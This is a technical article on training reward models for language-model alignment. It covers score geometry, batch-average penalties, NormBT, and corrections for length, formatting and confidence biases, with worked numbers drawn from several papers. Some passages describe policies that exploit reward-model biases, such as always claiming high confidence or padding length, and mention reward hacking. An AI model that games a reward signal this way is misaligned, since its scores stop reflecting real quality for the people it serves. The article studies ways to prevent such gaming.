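It is best to treat response times as an extra signal and record them while the annotator is only choosing. A strength label can't make up for a flaw the annotator missed, so hard material needs more reading time or expert annotators first. Before paying for a large dataset, a developer can collect a small one and train on it twice, once with the real strength labels and once with those labels shuffled among the comparisons. If the shuffled labels work just as well, the real ones add nothing.

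## Training so that scores do not follow the network's internal geometry

Even with good labels, training can change the size of a score for reasons that have more to do with the network than with the responses. The output weights and the hidden state are lists of numbers, or vectors, and each has a length and a direction. The score they produce can therefore also be written as

$$r = \|w\| \cdot \|h\| \cdot \cos\psi$$

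Here $\|w\|$ is the length of the output weights, $\|h\|$ is the length of the hidden state, and $\psi$ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the hidden state doubles in length but keeps its direction:

$$1 \times 90 \times 0.02 = 1.8$$
$$1 \times 180 \times 0.02 = 3.6$$

If every hidden state doubles in length, every gap between scores doubles too. A gap of 0.9 becomes 1.8, and the predicted preference rises from 71% to 86%, even though the network does not treat any feature of the responses differently. As with labelling noise, an uneven change does more harm than a uniform one, because lengthening only some hidden states changes the relative sizes of the gaps.

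The gap between two responses has the same form:

$$\Delta = \|w\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_2\| \cdot \cos\psi_\Delta$$

The middle factor, the representation distance, is the length of the difference between the two hidden states, and $\psi_\Delta$ is the angle between that difference and the output weights.

### Which factor grows during training

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tracked these factors in reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The output weights started at a length of about 1 and ended within about 2% of it. Training changes them little because the size of their gradient is the prediction error times the representation distance. This product is small early in training because the distance is small, and later because the error is small.

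The representation distance grew throughout training and varied more between pairs, so a minority of pairs ended up very far apart. This fits the earlier point that the loss on a single label keeps falling as the score gap widens. If the length of the output weight vector stays fixed, the network can widen a gap only by increasing the distance between the two representations or by aligning their difference more closely with the output weights.

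The measurements by Hong and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that uneven hidden-state lengths are the main reason reward models do worse on unfamiliar text. Two hidden states can move apart without either getting longer. If both have length 180 and point the same way, turning one by 10 degrees puts them 31 apart. In the paper's plots, the lengths of single hidden states run from about 174 to 186 in one model and from about 90.8 to 92.8 in another. At a fixed angle, these differences would change a score by at most 7% in the first model and 2% in the second. Most of the growth in these models' gaps therefore comes from changes of direction, which is also how a network would represent a real difference in quality.

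### What a penalty on the batch average does

To limit the growth, Hong and colleagues propose batch sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). It adds the squared average of all scores in a batch, the set of pairs used in one training step, to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{Bradley–Terry loss} + \lambda\, m^2, \qquad m = \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_i^{\text{chosen}} + r_i^{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

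$B$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The preprint attributes the benefit to a push on each score that is proportional to the score. Its equation 28 gives this push as $r/B$, so it would be strongest for extreme scores.

Differentiating the penalty gives a different answer. The square contributes $2m$, and each score makes up $1/(2B)$ of the average, so

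$$\frac{\partial\, m^2}{\partial r} = 2m \cdot \frac{1}{2B} = \frac{m}{B}$$

The penalty has the same gradient with respect to every score in the batch. The expression $r/B$ is the gradient of a different penalty, the sum of the squared scores divided by $2B$.

The table compares the two on a batch of two pairs. It also includes a penalty from the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library. That penalty squares the sum of the two scores in each pair, and the table averages it over the pairs. Positive numbers lower a score, negative numbers raise it, and all coefficients are 1.

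| Response | Score | Squared batch average | Push in equation 28 | Squared sum of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, chosen | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Pair A, rejected | −10 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Pair B, chosen | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Pair B, rejected | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Only the push in equation 28 shrinks the gap of 20 between pair A's scores of 10 and −10. The batch-average penalty lowers every score, which moves the −10 further from zero. If pair B had scores of 2 and −2, the batch average would be zero, and the penalty would not change pair A's scores.

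Over many batches, the batch-average penalty discourages spread in the pairs' midpoints, where a midpoint is the average of a pair's two scores. A pair whose two scores are both high raises the average of every batch it appears in, so the penalty pushes it down slightly more often than other pairs. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals the squared overall mean plus $1/B$ times the variance of the midpoints. Hong and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs, so if the average covers the whole batch, the variance has 1/128 of the weight of the squared mean. The penalty therefore acts directly only on offsets, though it may change gaps indirectly because all scores depend on the same network weights.

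In the abstract of the published version, Hong and colleagues still describe the penalty as both centring each batch on zero and constraining abnormally large scores. Penalising each squared score would be a different method, so anyone who reuses theirs should check which penalty the released code computes. The experiments can show that the penalty helps as implemented, but not that it helps by pushing hardest on extreme scores.

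### Tests on new prompts and new writers

In the main experiment, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models, so that the correct order was known. Hong and colleagues ran four tests, combining either training prompts or new prompts with fresh responses from either the same 17 models or four others. For three of the tests they report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

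Hong and colleagues compared the batch-average penalty with the ordinary loss and three alternatives. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between chosen and rejected scores once it reaches a set size. The normalised loss divides the gap by $\sqrt{r_{\text{chosen}}^2 + r_{\text{rejected}}^2}$, so doubling both scores leaves the loss unchanged. The separate-target loss adds terms that push chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which they expected to make the problem worse. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

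| Loss | Same prompts, same writers (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New writers (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| Batch-average penalty | 84.9% | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Hinge | 84.6% | 0.683 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| Normalised | 81.6% | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Separate targets | 83.8% | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.585 |

The penalty gave the best result in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, but the gains were small. An increase of 0.02 in τ puts about one more pair in a hundred in the right order, and for one of the four models the gains in τ were below 0.002. Performance fell more with new writers than with new prompts, as in LeVine and colleagues' tests with translated summaries.

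Results from the two alternative losses don't settle whether the length of the hidden states is to blame. The separate-target loss did worse than the ordinary loss, as predicted, but it also forces every prompt's scores to straddle zero. The normalised loss did worst, although it removes any advantage from larger scores. Hong and colleagues infer that the size of a score carries useful information and that developers should restrain it only gently. But the normalised loss changes more than the effect of length. It never lets the predicted preference exceed 80%, and it treats scores of 3 and 1 as a weaker preference than scores of 1 and −1. These changes could also explain why it did worst.

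### Policies trained on the penalised scores

Hong and colleagues next trained policies with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM's scores for the policy's responses levelled off in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

A larger experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset from the company Skywork. It compared the result with Skywork's own released model rather than a matching run, so other differences in training may have contributed. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts pairs by difficulty, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7% under the strongest penalty. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. Hong and colleagues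 consider this trade worthwhile because earlier research found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how good the trained policy will be.

For policy training, they chose a weaker penalty that gave 52.1% on hard pairs and 85.0% on easy ones. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that corrects for response length, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the policy trained on Skywork's scores. The "7% increase" in the paper's abstract is this 0.6-percentage-point difference in relative terms. Average response length changed much more, falling from 2,180 to 1,337.

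The shorter responses may be due to a relatively stronger KL penalty, which is a simpler explanation than better hidden states. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, but in the plotted training logs Skywork's scores span about six points and the penalised model's span about two. Unless the training code rescaled the scores, the KL penalty had more weight relative to the reward in the penalised model's run. A fair test would put both models' scores on a common scale or try several KL coefficients for each model.

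### Why near-identical responses teach the network little

Geometry also affects how much the network learns from each pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, start from the derivative of the loss for one pair. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to the gap is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. The gap equals $w \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is the difference between the hidden states. Multiplying the two gives the size of the update to the output weights:

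$$\text{update size} = \underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)}_{\text{prediction error}} \times \underbrace{\|h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\|}_{\text{representation distance}}$$

This is exact for the output weights. For the rest of the network, the derivation gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that responses with similar hidden states react similarly to a change in the weights. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between the distance and the sensitivity of the whole network. It was 0.93 for one base model, and for another it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later.

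The distance between the two responses' hidden states matters because training is meant to raise the chosen score and lower the rejected one at the same time. If the hidden states are nearly the same, any change to the weights moves both scores together, so the two updates almost cancel. One of the paper's examples is a pair of programs for finding a number's largest prime factor. They differ by a single letter, which makes one of them check whether the original number is prime instead of the candidate factor. The error makes that program useless, but the hidden states for the two programs are almost identical. A polite refusal and a set of harmful instructions are much further apart, so that pair produces a larger update even if the model's scores are equally wrong for both pairs.

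Xie and colleagues call this representation distance bias. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, updates still grew with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and updates.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\mu}{\|h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\| + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is a running average of the distance. After each step, the new $\mu$ is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the current batch's average. If $\mu$ is 20 and the next batch averages 30, $\mu$ becomes 21. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, so the network can't lower its loss by moving hidden states apart to shrink the weight.

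With a running average of 20, three invented pairs would produce these updates to the output weights:

| Pair | Gap | Prediction error | Distance | Ordinary update | NormBT update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical, wrong order | −1 | 0.731 | 2 | 1.5 | 14.6 |
| Very different, wrong order | −1 | 0.731 | 40 | 29.2 | 14.6 |
| Very different, right order | 2 | 0.119 | 40 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Under the ordinary loss, the pair that the model already ranks correctly produces an update three times as large as the one from the pair of nearly identical responses that it ranks incorrectly. NormBT makes the size of the update depend only on the error.

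### What NormBT improved

Xie and colleagues trained two base models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama with 3 billion, on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and training data | Average, ordinary | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
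| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Most of the gain is on reasoning pairs, as expected from the analysis. To measure chance variation, the researchers repeated the comparison with five random seeds on half of the Unified-Feedback sample. Reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points and the average by 1.5 ± 0.6 points.

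On Unified-Feedback, Xie and colleagues also tried adding a margin inside the loss, weighting the loss by the difference in ratings, and label smoothing, which treats each label as possibly wrong. None of these beat the ordinary loss on both base models. Replacing the running average with a fixed constant lowered the Gemma model's average to 67.8%, well below its average with ordinary training, because typical distances shift a lot as the network learns.

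In the same experiments, Hong and colleagues' penalty gave an average of 72.23%, against 72.25% without it, and slightly lower accuracy on reasoning. This suggests that the earlier gains depend on the setting, though one comparison on a different dataset doesn't refute them.

NormBT assumes that a pair of responses separated by a small distance is hard and informative. But two responses can also be close because they are equally good, leaving the annotator to guess. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method could amplify the noise from such guesses. They used curated data and removed pairs with identical ratings, so their results don't show how NormBT performs on hurriedly labeled data. In best-of-N selection, a larger reward model gave higher ratings to responses chosen using NormBT, but Xie and colleagues didn't train policies on NormBT scores.

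### From the size of an update to the size of a score

An update changes the network's weights, and a score is what the network outputs afterwards. A pair can cause large updates early in training and still end up with a small gap between its scores. However, updates and scores are connected because training stops after a limited number of steps.

The output weights show the connection most clearly. Suppose the hidden states stay fixed and one training step uses a single pair. The step moves the weights along the difference between the hidden states, and the gap measures the weights along that same difference, so the distance enters twice:

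$$\text{change in gap} = \text{step size} \times \text{prediction error} \times \text{distance}^2$$

For the two wrongly ordered pairs in the table, with distances of 2 and 40, the ordinary loss changes the second gap 400 times as fast as the first. NormBT divides by the distance once, which equalises how far each pair moves the weights but still leaves the second gap changing 20 times as fast. These ratios only illustrate the direction of the effect, because in a real network the hidden states also change and other pairs affect the same weights. The gap in a single-label pair has no natural stopping point, so a pair of very different responses may end training with a wide gap simply because its gap grew faster.

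The weights also matter when similar pairs have conflicting preferences. In the earlier example, the concise answer won 750 of 1,000 similar pairs, which gave a gap of 1.10 under ordinary training. If the 250 exceptions have half the representation distance of the others, NormBT gives each of them twice the weight. The weighted count is then 750 to 500, and the gap becomes $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. The concise answer still scores higher, but the gap no longer matches the choice rate, and a calibration check would show that the model is underconfident on these pairs.

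### Keeping the hidden states useful for writing

An older approach restricts what the hidden states can become instead of changing the scores or the updates. A reward model starts with hidden states that were good enough to write text and a new output layer with random weights. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, argue that fitting this random layer can distort what the network already knew. They keep the original layer that predicts the next token and train both layers on the same hidden states:

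$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{Bradley–Terry loss} + \alpha\cdot\text{text-generation loss}$$

In the simplest version, the second term rewards the network for giving the chosen responses a high probability. Yang and colleagues also tried two versions based on direct preference optimization but found the simplest one the most stable. With 40,000 training pairs, the simplest version raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on test data similar to the training data, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With ten times as much data, the gains were smaller, from 72.1% to 73.2% on the similar data and from 73.4% to 79.8% on the unfamiliar test. Freezing the hidden states gave only about 64% on the similar data, so training needs to adjust them somewhat.

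*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes a related method that trains a preference score and several rating predictions on the same hidden states, and reports that the ratings help prevent reward hacking on unfamiliar material. Both methods make it harder for the network to fit the preference labels with features that are useful for nothing else, but neither limits the length of a hidden state or the size of a gap.

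### Which method to try

A penalty on squared scores is the most direct choice when a few extreme scores dominate policy training. It adds almost no computation, but it shrinks justified gaps between scores along with spurious ones, so the developer has to tune its coefficient on held-out comparisons.

The batch-average and pair-sum penalties add equally little computation and suit a developer who wants scores centred near zero, but neither gives a score the same meaning on every prompt. Hugging Face leaves its pair-sum penalty off by default and gives 0.01 as an example coefficient. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops a reward model for images and text, tested a zero-centring penalty at strengths up to 0.1 and uses none in its recommended setup. Subtracting the model's average score after training also centres the scores, without changing the gaps between them.

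NormBT is worth trying when the data contain many nearly identical responses with reliable labels, such as correct programs and copies with one bug. The distance is already available during training, so using it adds negligible computation. On noisy data, a developer could cap the weight or have a second annotator check the closest pairs.

Text-generation regularisation suits small datasets and reward models that will be used on unfamiliar prompts. It adds a second loss to compute and a coefficient to tune, and one version needs memory for a frozen copy of the starting model.

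Nearly all the evidence for these methods concerns ranking. The exception is the Ties part of RewardBench 2, where NormBT raised the Gemma model's score from 11.2 to 14.8, which is still very low. Better accuracy, Kendall's τ or best-of-N selection doesn't prove that score gaps now measure the target quantity. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues measured calibration or compared score gaps with known differences in quality.

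A developer can test directly whether the distance between two answers' hidden states affects the gap between their scores. The developer first records the gap between a correct answer and a copy with one factual error. The developer then rewords the copy without changing its content, so that its hidden state moves further from the original's, and records the gap again. Rewording can make an answer better or worse, so the developer also rewords the correct answer in the same way and measures how much its score changes. If the gap widens by much more than that change, part of it comes from the distance between the hidden states rather than from the error.

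## Removing length, format and confident wording from the score

Rewording an answer can change its score by moving the hidden state, but some features of a text change the score simply because they were more common in chosen responses in the training data. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic example that if 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

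The shortcut also lowers the loss. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 per comparison. A model that scores the longer response higher by $\log 4$, about 1.39, has a loss of 0.50 using only length. Training therefore favours length as long as it improves the predictions the network already makes from content. Liu and colleagues show that if an attribute and quality were perfectly correlated, no one could tell from the labels which of the two the annotators cared about. In real data the correlation is imperfect, and the comparisons that a shorter response won help to separate length from quality.

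### How large the effects are

In *ODIN* (2024), researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland trained an ordinary reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The model ordered 86.8% of those pairs correctly, but only 39.3% of the pairs in which people chose the shorter response, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

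In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examined 33 public reward models on the responses in RewardBench. The absolute rank correlation between score and length averaged 0.29. Some of the models favour short answers, so the correlation was not always positive. The relation is not always linear either. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose steadily with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest.

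Formatting can matter as much as length. In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a typeset box, and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. Accuracy could then fall from above 95% to 73%, so some of the models' apparent skill at judging mathematics came from recognising the format.

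Confident wording has a similar effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added an instruction to RewardBench prompts asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) rating to otherwise identical responses. Both models in the main test clearly tended to score the version with the high rating higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the response.

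Reward models' preference for stated confidence is defensible for chosen responses, because a good answer deserves confidence, but it is a fault for rejected ones, and a policy can exploit it by always claiming certainty. When Leng and colleagues gave the rejected response the high confidence rating and the chosen response the low one, the reward models scored the rejected response higher much more often than before. Policies also stated mostly high confidence after RLHF, whereas their ratings had varied more before it. The reward models' preference is a likely cause, though this comparison alone doesn't prove it.

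### Subtracting the part that length predicts

A developer who already has a trained reward model can correct its scores without retraining it. Huang and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by asking what responses of a given length score on average. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of two responses and $\hat b(\ell)$ is the average score near length $\ell$, then

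$$\text{corrected gap} = (r_1 - r_2) - \big(\hat b(\ell_1) - \hat b(\ell_2)\big)$$

Suppose response 1 has 1,800 characters and scores 3.0, and response 2 has 600 characters and scores 2.4. In a large collection of scored responses, those with about 1,800 characters score 2.5 on average, and those with about 600 characters score 1.5. The gap expected from length alone is 1.0, and subtracting it from the actual gap of 0.6 leaves a corrected gap of −0.4. The predicted chance that a judge prefers response 1 falls from 65% to 40%.

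The average depends on which lengths count as "near". A narrow band contains too few responses, and a wide one can hide how the score changes with length. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the responses closest in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on responses far from the line, so that a few odd scores don't distort it. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored responses were enough for a useful estimate.

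On RewardBench, the regression cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A variant that first subtracts 0.001 from the score per character and then applies the regression raised accuracy the most, by an average of 3.11 points across the 33 models. Four models lost accuracy with this variant and five with the regression alone, by about one point at most.

A common remedy, subtracting 0.001 points per character, left a correlation of 0.21 with length. Scores have no unit, so the same penalty can be trivial for one reward model and overwhelming for another. To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues prompted five language models to answer normally, in detail and concisely, and checked how much their win rates changed. For eight reward models with a strong length bias, this measure of sensitivity ranged from 12% to 38% with the fixed penalty and from 9% to 12% with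 the regression.

The corrected scores also helped in policy training. Huang and colleagues took an existing collection with five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each instruction, and trained two policies on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Correcting the scores by regression raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 9.5 points for a Llama policy and about 7 for a Gemma policy, compared with using uncorrected scores. The benchmark applies its own length correction, so it partly shares the method's assumptions about how much length should count.

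Averaging raw scores across prompts can mislead because each prompt has a free offset. Suppose essay requests have an offset of 2 and quick factual questions an offset of 0. Essays are longer, so the regression attributes those 2 points to length and then penalises the longer of two answers to the same question. Predicting the score gap between two answers to the same prompt from their difference in length avoids this, because the offset cancels. Huang and colleagues do this when they correct a judge model's pairwise verdicts, and it would be safer for ordinary reward models too.

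### A separate output for length

*ODIN* deals with length during training. The reward model gets two output layers on the same hidden state, one for quality and one for length, and the sum of the two scores enters the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An extra term in the loss separates them:

$$\big|\text{corr}(\text{quality score}, \text{length})\big| - \text{corr}(\text{length score}, \text{length})$$

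Training lowers this term by making the quality score uncorrelated with length and the length score strongly correlated with length. A further penalty keeps the two layers' weights at right angles, and normalising the weights stops the network from satisfying both penalties by setting the quality weights to zero. After training, the developer discards the length score and uses only the quality score.

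In *ODIN*, the correlation between quality score and length fell to −0.03, and overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs in which people chose the shorter response, and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on the other pairs. When eight students compared responses of similar length, they preferred the ones from policies trained with *ODIN*.

The accuracy figures reveal something that the correlation hides. Together with the 66% share of longer winners, they imply that the quality score still favours the longer response in about 73% of test pairs. The ordinary model does so in 78%, and people did so in 66%. A score can be uncorrelated with length and still prefer length, because *ODIN* computes the correlation over a batch of different prompts. Take a batch with two prompts:

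| Prompt | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 100 tokens | 0.14 |
| Quick question | 200 tokens | 1.14 |
| Essay request | 800 tokens | 0 |
| Essay request | 900 tokens | 1 |

The longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts, yet the correlation between length and score across the four answers is zero. An offset of 0.14 on the quick question is enough to cancel it. The labels don't constrain these offsets, so the network can reduce the penalty by shifting them while still preferring the longer of two answers to the same prompt. This may not be the only reason for the remaining bias, but anyone who uses this kind of penalty should measure the correlation within prompts.

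### Adding examples in which the attribute doesn't help

Another approach changes the data so that the shortcut stops working. Liu and colleagues add to each comparison the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. Each prompt then has six responses, two on topic and four off topic. They label an on-topic response as better than an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses as tied.

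Each original comparison then yields eight new ones with a winner and six ties. A borrowed response is as likely to be long as short, so the longer response wins about half of the new comparisons that have a winner. If it won 80% of the original comparisons, it now wins about 53% of all comparisons with a winner, original and new. The ties train the model not to score one response above another for its length or formatting when neither answers the request. The loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so a tie specifies the size of the gap between them, which a single preference label does not.

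Training on the augmented data raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained using this reward model reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.5% for one trained using the ordinary reward model.

But telling a recipe from an answer about tax is easy, and the network can learn to check the topic and still score the longer response higher when both are on topic. The method also treats every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact, though some of these features, such as correct spelling or the absence of abuse, are part of quality.

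Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use harder examples. In Crome, their method, a language model lists the qualities that should decide between answers, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of them. Training the reward model to prefer the better version teaches it to respond to that quality. Crome also places pairs of responses under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), Liu and colleagues weaken the influence of unwanted attributes, whereas Crome strengthens the influence of wanted ones.

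Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods on RewardBench, with Bradley–Terry reward models trained from three base models:

| Base model | Ordinary training | Liu and colleagues' augmentation | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's advantage over the earlier augmentation came mostly from safety and reasoning. On difficult chat pairs, it did slightly worse with two of the three base models. Training on the rewrites without the ties lowered accuracy, so teaching a model which qualities to value is not enough to make it ignore irrelevant ones.

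The ties under unrelated questions require no rewriting, so they avoid the accidental changes that led Reber and colleagues to rewrite each text twice. Crome's rewrites that change an answer's quality still carry that risk. For example, a more accurate version of an answer may also be longer, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. Srivastava and colleagues expect the ties to counteract this because the ties include the rewritten pairs.

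### Penalising different scores for the same meaning

Wu and colleagues built *reWordBench* by applying 28 kinds of edit to the pairs in RewardBench. Some, such as paraphrases and typing errors, imitate ordinary variation. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding a comment reading "bad" after every line of the correct program. Ten leading reward models, including three judge models, all lost accuracy, often to below chance. Some edits hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically. An accuracy test would miss this instability, which could still disturb policy training.

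To reduce it, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings and added a penalty for scoring a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ differently:

$$\text{loss} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, and $\alpha$ was 10 in most experiments. Suppose a response rated 3 scores 3.0 and its paraphrase scores 2.5. The rating term is zero, but the penalty is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5, so training pulls the two scores together.

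| Type of pair | Original text, ordinary | Original text, penalty | Edited text, ordinary | Edited text, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The method's main advantage is that training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of edit. However, accuracy on the original text fell by 2 to 6 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original benchmark rewards overfitting, and the results on boxed answers support this explanation. It doesn't account for the safety pairs, where accuracy also fell on edited text. In one test, a language model chose the better of two outputs, each the highest-scoring of 64 samples under one of the reward models. Across this test and a related one that fine-tuned the policy on selected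 responses, the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons.

### Making stated confidence match quality

Stated confidence needs a different treatment, because a good reward model should favour high confidence in a right answer and low confidence in a wrong one. Leng and colleagues propose two ways to achieve this, both named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

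PPO-M changes the reward model. It starts from a trained one and continues training on copies of each response with a high and a low confidence rating attached. With $c$ for the chosen response and $j$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(c,\text{high}) - r(c,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(j,\text{low}) - r(j,\text{high})\big)$$

Each term compares two copies of the same response that differ only in their confidence rating. As with any single preference label, the size of the reward gap depends partly on the training schedule. Here, that gap is the reward a confidence statement earns. The method also treats chosen answers as correct, although a chosen answer may be wrong and only less bad than the rejected one. Leng and colleagues limit this problem by keeping only pairs whose scores are far apart.

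PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during policy training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. Above the average, high confidence earns a bonus and low confidence a deduction. Below it, the signs are reversed. The size of the adjustment is

$$0.5 \times |\text{score}| \times (\text{confidence} - 0.5)$$

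with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1 and an answer scores 2. A stated confidence of 0.9 raises its score to 2.4, and a confidence of 0.2 lowers it to 1.7. An answer that scores 0.5 drops to 0.4 if it claims a confidence of 0.9.

This formula depends on each prompt's offset and on where zero falls, and preference labels determine neither. The running average mixes scores from different prompts, so an excellent answer to a prompt with a low offset can count as below average. The factor $|\text{score}|$ depends on the zero point, so adding 10 to every score in the example raises the same confident answer's bonus from 0.4 to 2.4. A developer who uses PPO-C should at least centre the scores, and preferably compare each answer with others to the same prompt.

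In the experiments, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence rating. Across two model families and six question sets, both methods brought the policies' stated confidence closer to their accuracy than ordinary PPO did. On a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered a Llama policy's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. Requesting confidence ratings during training without changing the reward worked less well than either method, so the reward change accounts for at least part of the gain.

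### When the longer answer is better

All corrections for length are difficult because longer answers sometimes deserve a higher score. Huang and colleagues state that their estimate assumes true rewards are equal on average for any two lengths. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of two kinds of request. For "How do I apply for a visa?", a long answer lists every step and is truly worth 2 points more than a short one. For "What is the capital of Australia?", a long answer is worth no more than a short one. In both cases, the reward model adds an undeserved 0.5 points to the long answer.

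| Request | True gap, long minus short | Reward model's gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa application | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Capital of Australia | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

Length predicts an average gap of 1.5, so the correction subtracts 1.5 even though only 0.5 was undeserved. The complete visa answer loses half its advantage, and the policy learns to avoid long answers to the other question although they do no harm. The corrected scores don't vary with length on average, so the correction would still pass a correlation test.

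Huang and colleagues' method can scale the correction by a constant. A value of one third would restore the true gaps here, and an edit test could suggest it. If padding an answer without adding content raises its score by 0.5, then about 0.5 of the predicted 1.5 is undeserved. One constant is enough only if the undeserved share of the effect is the same everywhere, and in real data it probably varies with the request.

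A correction that depends on the prompt could handle this. Bu and colleagues proposed one, ALBM, in 2025. According to Zhao and colleagues, it analyses the prompt and reweights the reward accordingly. In the example, such a method could leave the scores of the visa answers nearly unchanged and correct the others. It would need evidence of which requests call for detail, and the preference labels provide this only if annotators preferred long answers to those requests because of their content.

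Zhao and colleagues use a nonlinear correction for length. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, which acquires a length bias. A small second network then learns to predict the score from length alone, fitting whatever curve appears in the data. After that, the two networks train alternately for eight steps each. The reward model trains on the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for correlation with the small network's prediction, and the small network then trains to predict the new scores.

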